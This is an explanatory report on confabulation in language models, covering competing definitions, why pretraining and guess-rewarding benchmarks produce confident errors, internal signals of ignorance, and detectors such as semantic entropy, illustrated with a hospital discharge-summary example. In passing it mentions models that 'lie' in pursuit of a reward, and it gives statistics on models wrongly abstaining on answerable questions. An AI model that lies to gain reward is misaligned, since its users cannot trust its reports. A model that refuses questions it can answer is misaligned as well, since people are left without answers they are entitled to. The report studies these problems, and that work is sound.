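# Confabulation in Language Model Output and the Limits of Sampled Testing

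## What confabulation means

In artificial intelligence, confabulation is false or unsupported content that a language model states confidently. Many people call it hallucination. For example, a chatbot may cite a court case that does not exist, or a summary of a medical file may list a drug the patient never took. False statements usually read just like the true ones around them, so a reader has to check other sources to tell them apart.

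### How a model produces text

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model learns these probabilities through training on a very large body of writing. According to the generative AI volume of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), such models generate outputs that approximate the statistical distribution of their training data. The resulting sentences are often true, but no step in this process compares them with the world, and nothing in the output marks whether a statement was checked or guessed.

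Because the software draws tokens at random, one question can get several answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. When asked for the drug's target, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Only the random seed, the number that fixes the draws, differs between the runs.

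In a hypothetical example, the correct token after "KRAS G12" is "C", but the model gives "D" a probability of 0.6 and "C" a probability of 0.4. About six in ten runs will then give the wrong answer. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts these probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and at T = 0.5 the probability of "D" rises to 0.69. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In this example, greedy decoding gives the wrong answer on every run.

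Many systems use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents before the model answers and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, the text that the model receives. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains that this kind of retrieval grounds answers in a pre-approved set of sources without changing the model's parameters. A model may also abstain, by declining to answer or outputting that the answer is not known. To find out how often a system is wrong, developers run it on a test set, a finite collection of inputs, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each output is correct.

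### A word from neurology

Neurologists used "confabulation" long before computer scientists did, to mean false memories that a patient reports without intending to deceive. Most known cases follow brain damage, such as an aneurysm in an artery at the front of the brain, or accompany dementia or Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder that usually comes after years of heavy drinking. The accounts tend to be coherent, and patients often build them from real experiences. For example, a man may say that a visit he made weeks ago happened yesterday. Patients are typically sure of their accounts, even when shown contrary evidence. One study found that Korsakoff patients were prone to confabulate when the appropriate answer was "I don't know".

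That last detail is probably the best argument for applying the word to AI, because it describes a gap filled fluently without any intent to deceive. "Hallucination" fits less well, since in medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model answering a trivia question perceives nothing. Its meaning in machine learning has also shifted. Farquhar and colleagues note that it first described the filling in of ungrounded details, sometimes as a deliberate strategy. Researchers on text generation then used it for output unfaithful to a source document. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), from the same Oxford group, OATML, notes that the word had come to cover almost every kind of error.

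People object to both words because they make a program sound like a person. NIST records this complaint from commenters about "hallucination" and "fabrication", and itself uses "confabulation", which has the same problem because it describes what brain-damaged patients do. The analogy with patients is also loose in an important way. Several theories of clinical confabulation hold that a healthy brain checks a memory after retrieving it and that this check has failed in the patient, but the sampling loop described above never had such a check.

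Farquhar and colleagues agree that such metaphors need care but think the spread of "hallucination" suggests that it refers to something important. The field has not settled on a replacement. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication".

### Three definitions that conflict

Choosing the word would matter less if everyone who chose it meant the same thing.

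NIST's definition is the widest. It covers "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. It also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts what the model generated earlier in the same context. The definition applies whatever the cause of the error, and anyone who can check the facts can apply it to a single document.

Farquhar and colleagues want a narrower category because they think errors with different causes should not share a name. They define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that the answer is sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude consistent errors learned from common misconceptions in the training data, as well as systematic failures of reasoning. This definition suits their detection method, semantic entropy,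 which detects answers that change in meaning from one sample to the next. Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes, and he thought the most dangerous failures were those where a system is "confident and systematic".

Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the cover term, restrict it to confident errors, and give the name "confabulation" to the errors that do not go away. They call an answer confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. (They also asked models for a confidence score in percent, but wrong answers came with high scores and refusals with scores near zero, so the number added little to the wording.) Their procedure starts from a question that the model has answered wrongly. They ask it again in paraphrases that add no hints, under different instructions and at different temperatures,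 and then label the question as follows:

- If any of these attempts produces the correct answer, the error is a semantic illusion.
- If none does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is "expressed uncertainty", which they do not count as a hallucination.
- If every attempt produces a wrong answer with no sign of doubt, the error is a confabulation.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues suppose that something similar happens when a model answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. In their view, the model contains the information, but the phrasing leads it to the wrong answer. A confabulation in their sense suggests that the information is missing or inaccessible, which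 they consider closer to the clinical meaning.

The sotorasib question shows how badly these definitions conflict. Suppose four models each answer it ten times, and each model's first answer is wrong. Suppose also that rephrasing the question or changing the settings produces the same pattern of answers as repeating it.

| Ten answers | NIST | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
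| Six G12D, four G12C (correct) | Six confabulations | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Ten G12D | Ten confabulations | Consistent error, so no confabulation | Confabulation |
| Ten wrong answers that name various targets | Ten confabulations | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Nine G12D, one "I don't know" | Nine confabulations | Probably none, since nine answers agree | Expressed uncertainty |

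The two definitions give opposite results in the top two rows. Farquhar and colleagues treat a model that wavers between right and wrong answers as the standard case of confabulation, while Kim and colleagues give it another name. A model that always repeats the same error is confabulating under Kim and colleagues' definition but not under Farquhar and colleagues'. Both definitions cover a model that produces a new wrong target each time, because Kim and colleagues require only that the correct answer never appear.

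Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, though they use the term differently. The later usage has not displaced the earlier one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, still describes confabulation as answers that are arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated generations. Anyone who reads that a method "detects confabulations" therefore has to find out which kind, because a method that finds answers that vary between generations may miss those that stay the same.

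In the rest of this report, "confabulation" without a qualifier has a broad sense close to NIST's: false or unsupported content that a model states confidently. An *unstable wrong answer* is one whose meaning changes when the same question is sampled again. A *persistent wrong answer* is one that recurs under every rephrasing and setting tried. Whether an answer counts as persistent depends on what was tried, so the greedy model in the earlier example would look persistently wrong to anyone who never raised its temperature. Kim and colleagues make the same point about their own labels. Further attempts can change a label from "confabulation" to "semantic illusion" but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper bound on the share of questions for which the model really cannot reach the answer.

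### What researchers have been counting

Kim and colleagues also checked how other researchers use the term "hallucination". They collected 91 papers with the word in the title, all about text models and published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 36 defined hallucination as any factual error, 32 as a confident factual error, 19 as output unfaithful to a given document, and 4 as output that contradicts itself. Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty.

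The team then surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, before showing them the proposed categories. All but one agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, and four said that their own work had done so. Nineteen said that the availability of knowledge, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one it has, was among the most important ways to classify these errors. The sample is small, and the respondents may differ from authors who did not take part. But the audit, which does not depend on anyone's recollection, supports the same conclusion, so two papers that report a "hallucination rate" may well have counted different things.

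The team's own experiment shows how much the count depends on such choices. They put factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and used the procedure above to sort the questions the models got wrong. At first every instruction asked only for an answer. Then they added one that told the model to reply "I don't know" if uncertain.

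| Share of wrongly answered questions | Confabulation (Kim's sense) | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| With "I don't know" allowed | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The drop from 0.36 to 0.04 is partly a product of the labelling rule. If no attempt is correct, a single "I don't know" under any of the conditions means the question no longer counts as confabulation, even though the model's answer to the original prompt is as wrong as before. The experiment is still useful because it shows that, for most of the questions these models never got right, there was some simple instruction under which they abstained. They guess without one because of how developers train and score them.

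Rephrasing a question usually does not correct a semantic illusion, even though these errors are called "recoverable". For the typical question in this group, only about 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Someone who asked in three different ways would most likely get three wrong answers and might reasonably conclude that the error was persistent. The shares come from small models answering short trivia questions without documents, and would surely be different for a larger model or for one that summarises a patient's file.

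### Lies, unfaithful summaries and false sources

Confabulation is easy to confuse with some neighbouring failures that call for different remedies.

A lie requires a speaker who believes one thing and asserts another in order to deceive. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from cases in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and they put the verb in quotation marks. A reader cannot tell from the text alone which has happened, because either process could produce the same false sentence. A correct answer to a reworded version of the question is evidence that the model had access to the information, but it is not evidence of whether the model withheld it on purpose.

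Unfaithfulness is judged by comparing an output with a supplied document, so it is different from falsehood. If a hospital record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, a summary that repeats the allergy is faithful but false. If the record does not mention smoking and the summary calls the patient a smoker, the statement is unfaithful even if the patient smokes. The broad sense of confabulation includes the invented smoking history because it is unsupported, even if it is true. It does not include omissions, because a model that leaves out a real allergy has invented nothing, although the omission may be dangerous.

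The hardest case is a model that repeats a false source. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg made up a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly caused sore eyes and darkened skin around them after exposure to blue light from screens. The researchers described it in blog posts and in two preprints, papers that no reviewer had yet assessed. They left plenty of clues that it was fake: the ending "-mania" belongs to psychiatry, the lead author worked at a university that does not exist, and the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* and Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* report that popular chatbots still presented bixonimania as a real condition. Microsoft Copilot's output described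 it as "intriguing and relatively rare". Some human authors made the same mistake, citing one of the preprints in a paper that the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published and then retracted in March 2026.

Under NIST's definition this is confabulation, since the content is false and the chatbots stated it confidently. Farquhar and colleagues would exclude it if the chatbots gave the same answer every time, because they set aside consistent errors caused by bad training data. For Kim and colleagues it would depend on whether some rewording of the prompt got a model to output that the disease was a hoax. The broad sense also includes the case, but it is borderline because people invented the disease and the models repeated it. If a chatbot had added a number of sufferers that appeared in none of the planted texts, the model would have invented that figure itself.

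The difference matters in practice. A grader who checks only whether a source supports each statement would have passed the bixonimania answers, because a source did support them. Teaching a model to abstain when it lacks information might not have helped either, because false information was available. Better information seems to have helped, since several chatbots began to give corrected answers after *Nature* described the hoax in April 2026.

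### A hospital and its discharge summaries

Suppose a hospital discharges 100,000 patients a year. Each needs a discharge summary, from which the family doctor learns the diagnosis, the treatment given, which drugs to continue and what to watch for. Writing these summaries takes doctors a lot of time, so the hospital uses software that puts each patient's record into a prompt and has a language model draft the summary from it. NIST lists almost exactly this use as a risk, because a confabulated summary of patient information could lead doctors to a wrong diagnosis or the wrong treatment.

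Before putting the system into service, the hospital tested it on 1,000 past records. Graders compared each draft with its record and found no serious invented statements. They counted a statement as a serious invention if the record didn't support it and it could change a patient's treatment, such as a mention of a blood thinner that nobody had prescribed or a follow-up scan that nobody had ordered.

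The graders looked only for invented statements, so they did not count omissions or errors that the model had copied faithfully from the record. They also read only one draft for each record. If the model would have invented a prescription for a certain patient in one run out of five, they probably read a draft without it. The hospital now wants to know how many of next year's 100,000 summaries will contain a serious invented statement, and those 1,000 drafts are its only evidence.

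## Why language models confabulate

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text, which produces a *base model* that predicts the next token well. In post-training, they adjust the base model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers, partly to make false statements rarer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that confabulation arises in pretraining, which produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They also argue that it survives post-training because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

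The *Nature* article grew out of a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The preprint has much the same theory under different theorem numbers but lacks the experiment described below.

### Errors that pretraining produces

People could use a model that output only true statements to tell true statements from false ones, because it would give true statements a high probability and false ones almost none. So if nothing in the training text distinguishes true statements of a certain kind from false ones, a model fitted to that text will produce false ones too.

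To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the sizes of the sets. They assume that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to statements in E. They then set up a sorting task in which half the items come from the source of the training text, and so are valid, and half are errors picked at random from E. The model's own probabilities do the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of items that end up on the wrong side is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". For any model,

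err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training source. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling its probabilities for those statements up or down.

The factor of two comes from counting both kinds of sorting mistake. A false statement above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the sorting error, but the model outputs it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Valid statements below the threshold add q/2 to the sorting error, where q is their total share of the training source. A well-calibrated model also puts a total probability of about q below the threshold. The valid statements there can take up at most |V|/|E| of it, since each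 has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, so the base model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364. No date passes it, so δ is zero. Classifying dates by this threshold rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the items in the sorting task wrong. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 0.997, almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

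A model that guesses at a date it doesn't know gives a different wrong answer each time. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### Facts that appear once

Real training text mentions some people's birthdays thousands of times and others never. Turning the argument into an error rate requires estimating how often a question will concern someone whose birthday the text leaves out, using only the data that is there. Alan Turing devised a method for this kind of estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next item is new is the share of items seen exactly once so far.

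Suppose someone collects 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. The estimated chance that the next statement concerns a new person is then 20%. This works because a statement drawn at random from the pile can stand in for the next one to arrive. It concerns someone missing from the other 999 only if that person appears once in the full pile, and the chance of drawing such a statement is 200 in 1,000. The estimate is also quite precise for large samples. With a million independent statements, it is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true chance at 99% confidence, according to a guarantee used in the supplementary proofs of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

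A model has no basis for guessing the birthday of a person missing from its training text. The proof represents this by treating the true date as if it were drawn after training, which makes no difference to the model. But a calibrated base model still names dates for such people as often as the training source does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. Its error rate should therefore be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. For example, Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

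The number of people whose birthdays the training text mentions only once matters because it indicates how many people's birthdays the text never mentions. A model may have memorised every birthday mentioned once, so the argument does not imply that it gets those wrong.

The 20% figure is also rounded. The full theorem subtracts 2/364 for birthdays, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a training set of N examples, and δ. With δ at zero, the lower bound is about 18% for 100 million examples and only about 8% for one million. The proofs also describe a calibrated model with an error rate close to this bound. It memorises every answer it has seen. For people whose answers it has not seen, it abstains as often as the training source does and otherwise picks a date at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text therefore does not solve the problem, because a calibrated model reproduces how often the writers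 abstained, and their gaps in knowledge differ from the model's.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. The theory predicts this because the bound subtracts the miscalibration term δ. However, a simulation is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

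Rarity doesn't explain every confabulation. Invented references have been a prominent kind, even though books and articles are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how neural networks store such information, since a plain database of titles would do better. Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 put the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" at 2 or 3, probably in part because it processes tokens and not letters, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. Models also copy falsehoods from their training text, as chatbots did with bixonimania. Copying should produce persistent wrong answers more often than ignorance does, because the text supplies a particular false answer to repeat.

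The hospital's discharge summaries depend on facts, such as a patient's drugs, that are in the prompt but not in the training text. The hospital can therefore learn very little about its drafts from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. Errors are more likely to start when the record leaves something out and the model fills the gap.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday has a positive expected score, so a model never gains by abstaining under this kind of grading.

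Whether a benchmark penalizes errors can change which model ranks first. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

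*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten influential tests from the leaderboards of mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers out of ten. Under its instructions, an abstention may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Exam boards solved this long ago by taking marks off for wrong answers. If an error costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 therefore sets a threshold of 75%. The guess at 60% confidence now earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so abstaining is better, while an answer at 80% confidence still earns 0.2. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip. By its own formula the penalty is 3.)

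Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which makes the test what they call an *open rubric*. Without that statement, a model lacks the information to distinguish a quiz that rewards guesses from a task in which an error does harm. They also want existing popular tests to use open rubrics, because developers give less attention to separate hallucination tests.

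A February 2026 experiment tested the idea on four models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The aim was to see whether the scoring would favour a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Penalty not stated, errors cost 0 | Stated: errors cost 0 | Stated: errors cost 1 |
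|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every score under ordinary grading, so a developer who watches the leaderboard would leave it out. It raises every score under an open rubric, but the gains in the middle column deserve some suspicion because they come from a different procedure. Errors carry no penalty in that column, which makes abstaining pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

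To my mind the more informative comparison leaves out the safeguard altogether.

When each error lost one point, stating this in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. These models do adjust to a stated penalty, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

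This experiment shows that the scoring would favour a more cautious system, but it didn't involve training a model against an open rubric. The claim that leaderboards cause developers to build overconfident models therefore still rests on an argument about incentives, which is plausible because developers do select models by these scores. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A hospital could state one because it writes the prompt, but it would still have to check that the model followed the instruction.

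### Signals of ignorance inside the model

A model can abstain at the right moments only if some internal signal distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in the small open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They then used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

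Some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four types of entity. One was active for "Yellow Submarine" and another for "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song. The best of these features were in the middle layers of the network.

To test whether the features affect the model's answers, the team changed them artificially while Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature pushed refusals to almost 100%, and could make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The model normally refused a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the "known" feature was strengthened. On average, though, strengthening that feature lowered refusals only slightly,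 and all the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The changes were about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, so they show what the features can do but not how much they matter in ordinary use.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why models still guess if the signal exists. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which they had removed. Just before the model produced its first token, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The difference, which they call the commit-abstain margin, predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

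On average, the margin was clearly lower for unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The team then looked for the parts of each network that determine whether it answers or abstains. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while pushing all of them to open or to close. The components whose gates did not move with this push made up a median of 5.2% of the network. Components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstaining, which often come too late to reverse a decision to answer.

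Interventions partly supported this account. Moderately amplifying the abstention components cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but it raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Amplifying the commitment components had the opposite effect, and a tenfold amplification nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions. Even a thousandfold amplification of the abstention components did not eliminate wrongful answers.

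The commitment components do more than push a model toward answering. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that they also carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer. If the components only promoted answering, removing them should make a model abstain more. Instead, removing them caused far more switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%), and the models became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions.

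A small network trained on the circuit's activity decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone, and cut the rate of wrongful abstentions from 0.320 to 0.127. A rival detector that uses a model's full internal activity did better in some comparisons, so the signal is probably not confined to the circuit. The study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a misremembered drug target. But the study fits the hospital's problem better than most trivia tests do, because a record that never mentions smoking is much like a passage without the answer.

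### Is confabulation inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that confabulation is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) begins with a diagonal argument. If all possible models and all possible inputs are listed, and the correct answer to input *i* is defined as something other than what model *i* outputs, then every model is wrong at least once. But these correct answers are defined only by their difference from the models' outputs, and "I don't know" counts as wrong. A second theorem states that each model makes infinitely many errors, but the printed proof assigns input *k* to model *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so it again guarantees only one error per model. Assigning infinitely many inputs to every model would repair the proof, though abstentions would still count as errors.

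Mohsin and colleagues next argue from the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, so a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. But a model that answers the easy cases and abstains on the others need not be wrong. Mohsin and colleagues themselves write that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness", which is a limitation but not a confabulation. The same reply applies to their point that a finite model can't store unlimited arbitrary facts, because a model can lack a fact without inventing one.

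The error bound for birthdays allows a model to abstain but requires calibration. A model that outputs "I don't know" whenever someone asks for the missing birthday makes no errors, but it gives probability 1 to a response that has probability 0 in the training source, which in this example always names the date. The miscalibration term δ is therefore 1, and the lower bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues offer a more useful counterexample in their preprint, a system that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and abstains on everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can stop a model's probabilities from matching the training distribution, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training than before.

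Another line of theory, known as language generation in the limit, studies an algorithm that sees more and more examples from an unknown language and must keep producing new strings that belong to it. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that for any error rate above zero, some collections of languages allow that rate and no lower one. Their result assumes that the algorithm must output a string at every step, and it concerns uncountable collections, whose languages can't all be put in a list. Earlier work had already shown that for every countable collection, an algorithm can stop making errors after a finite time. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, so these results don't prove that real models must confabulate. They also offer little reassurance, because they don't limit how long the finite time can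 be.

So the strong claim fails for any system that may abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* draws the same conclusion and adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. In practice, the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested wrongly abstained on about a third of answerable questions and still answered over a quarter of the unanswerable ones. A cruder push towards caution led to fewer answers to unanswerable questions but more wrongful abstentions. A system that answers a wide range of questions and can't reliably detect what it doesn't know will make some errors, though no theorem fixes the rate.

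Retrieval and tools reduce the number of questions on which a model has to guess. A search can put a rarely mentioned birthday into the prompt, and a calculator can replace a guessed sum. But when the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess, and retrieval can't stop a model from misreading or miscounting what is already in the prompt. The hospital's software always supplies the patient's record. If the record doesn't mention smoking, the model can write "not recorded", and nothing in the mathematics prevents it. The hospital can only find out by testing whether the model does so reliably.

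## How confabulations are detected and counted

To learn how often a model confabulates, someone has to decide which outputs are wrong. Clinicians can compare a draft summary with the patient's record, but they can't do this carefully for 100,000 drafts a year. Researchers have therefore built detectors, which are programs that flag doubtful answers without access to the correct ones. A detector can warn a reader about a single answer, but a failure rate for the whole system also depends on which denominator the tester chooses and how often the grader is wrong.

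### Semantic entropy

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues at OATML published what is probably the best-known confabulation detector. It measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning.

1. The software samples ten answers at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. It also takes one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which stands for the answer a user would get.
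2. A second language model sorts the ten answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group when the question is about the capital of France.
3. The software computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If the ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers give 0, even if they are all wrong. A developer picks a threshold, and the system abstains or shows a warning when the entropy exceeds it.

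This version counts answers, so it works with commercial models that return only text. The standard version weights the groups by the model's probabilities. The two versions performed about equally well.

Every answer to a given question gets the same score. If a model names the right target for sotorasib in four runs out of ten and the same wrong one in the other six, the entropy is 0.67 nats whichever answer the user sees, so the warning will also appear on correct answers.

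Grouping can also go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the software put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

The OATML team tested semantic entropy on five question datasets with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance performance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698.

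These models are now old. Some of the question collections come with passages that contain the answers, but the team left the passages out because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. The hospital's software, by contrast, always gives the model the record, so the errors that remain may be of a different kind.

Long texts need extra steps because a sampled summary may give the same facts in a different order. For biographies written by GPT-4, the team split each text into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the entropies. This method did better than the simpler checks in a small test of 150 claims about 21 people, but it needs more computation for each additional claim.

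### Wrong answers that stay the same

Kim and colleagues measured how often a wider range of methods misses persistent wrong answers. They tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using the same labels and the same two models as before, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels.

Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating uncertainty. The table shows the average share of errors that they missed.

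| Instructions used for labelling | Persistent wrong answers | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| "I don't know" also allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

Persistent errors were at first no harder to detect than semantic illusions. Once the instructions allowed "I don't know", the model expressed doubt in many of these cases instead of making an error, and the detectors missed half of the errors that remained. This makes sense because no instruction had led the model to express doubt in those cases. The detectors' results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points around the 50.4% average, so a particular detector could be much better or worse.

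The persistent errors that Kim and colleagues call a blind spot were rare in this experiment. Of 100 wrongly answered questions, about 4 were persistent errors under the second set of instructions, and the detectors would miss about 2 of them. About 64 were semantic illusions, and the detectors would miss 23 of those. Most of the undetected errors could therefore have been corrected by some rewording.

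The team also penalizes detectors for giving high scores to cases of "expressed uncertainty", which they don't regard as hallucinations. That seems too harsh, because the model's answer to the original prompt may still be confident and wrong, and a user would want a warning.

Correcting persistent errors was harder than finding them. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% to 4% of the persistent errors. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often did not contain the fact the model needed.

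The results show that a detector's success depends on the kind of error. They come from only two small models and short factual questions, so they don't give a miss rate for a larger model or for summaries of medical records.

### Looking inside the model

If the answers show no sign of doubt, a detector can use the model's internal activity instead. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, these detectors did better on persistent errors than those that relied on the wording of the answer or on agreement between samples.

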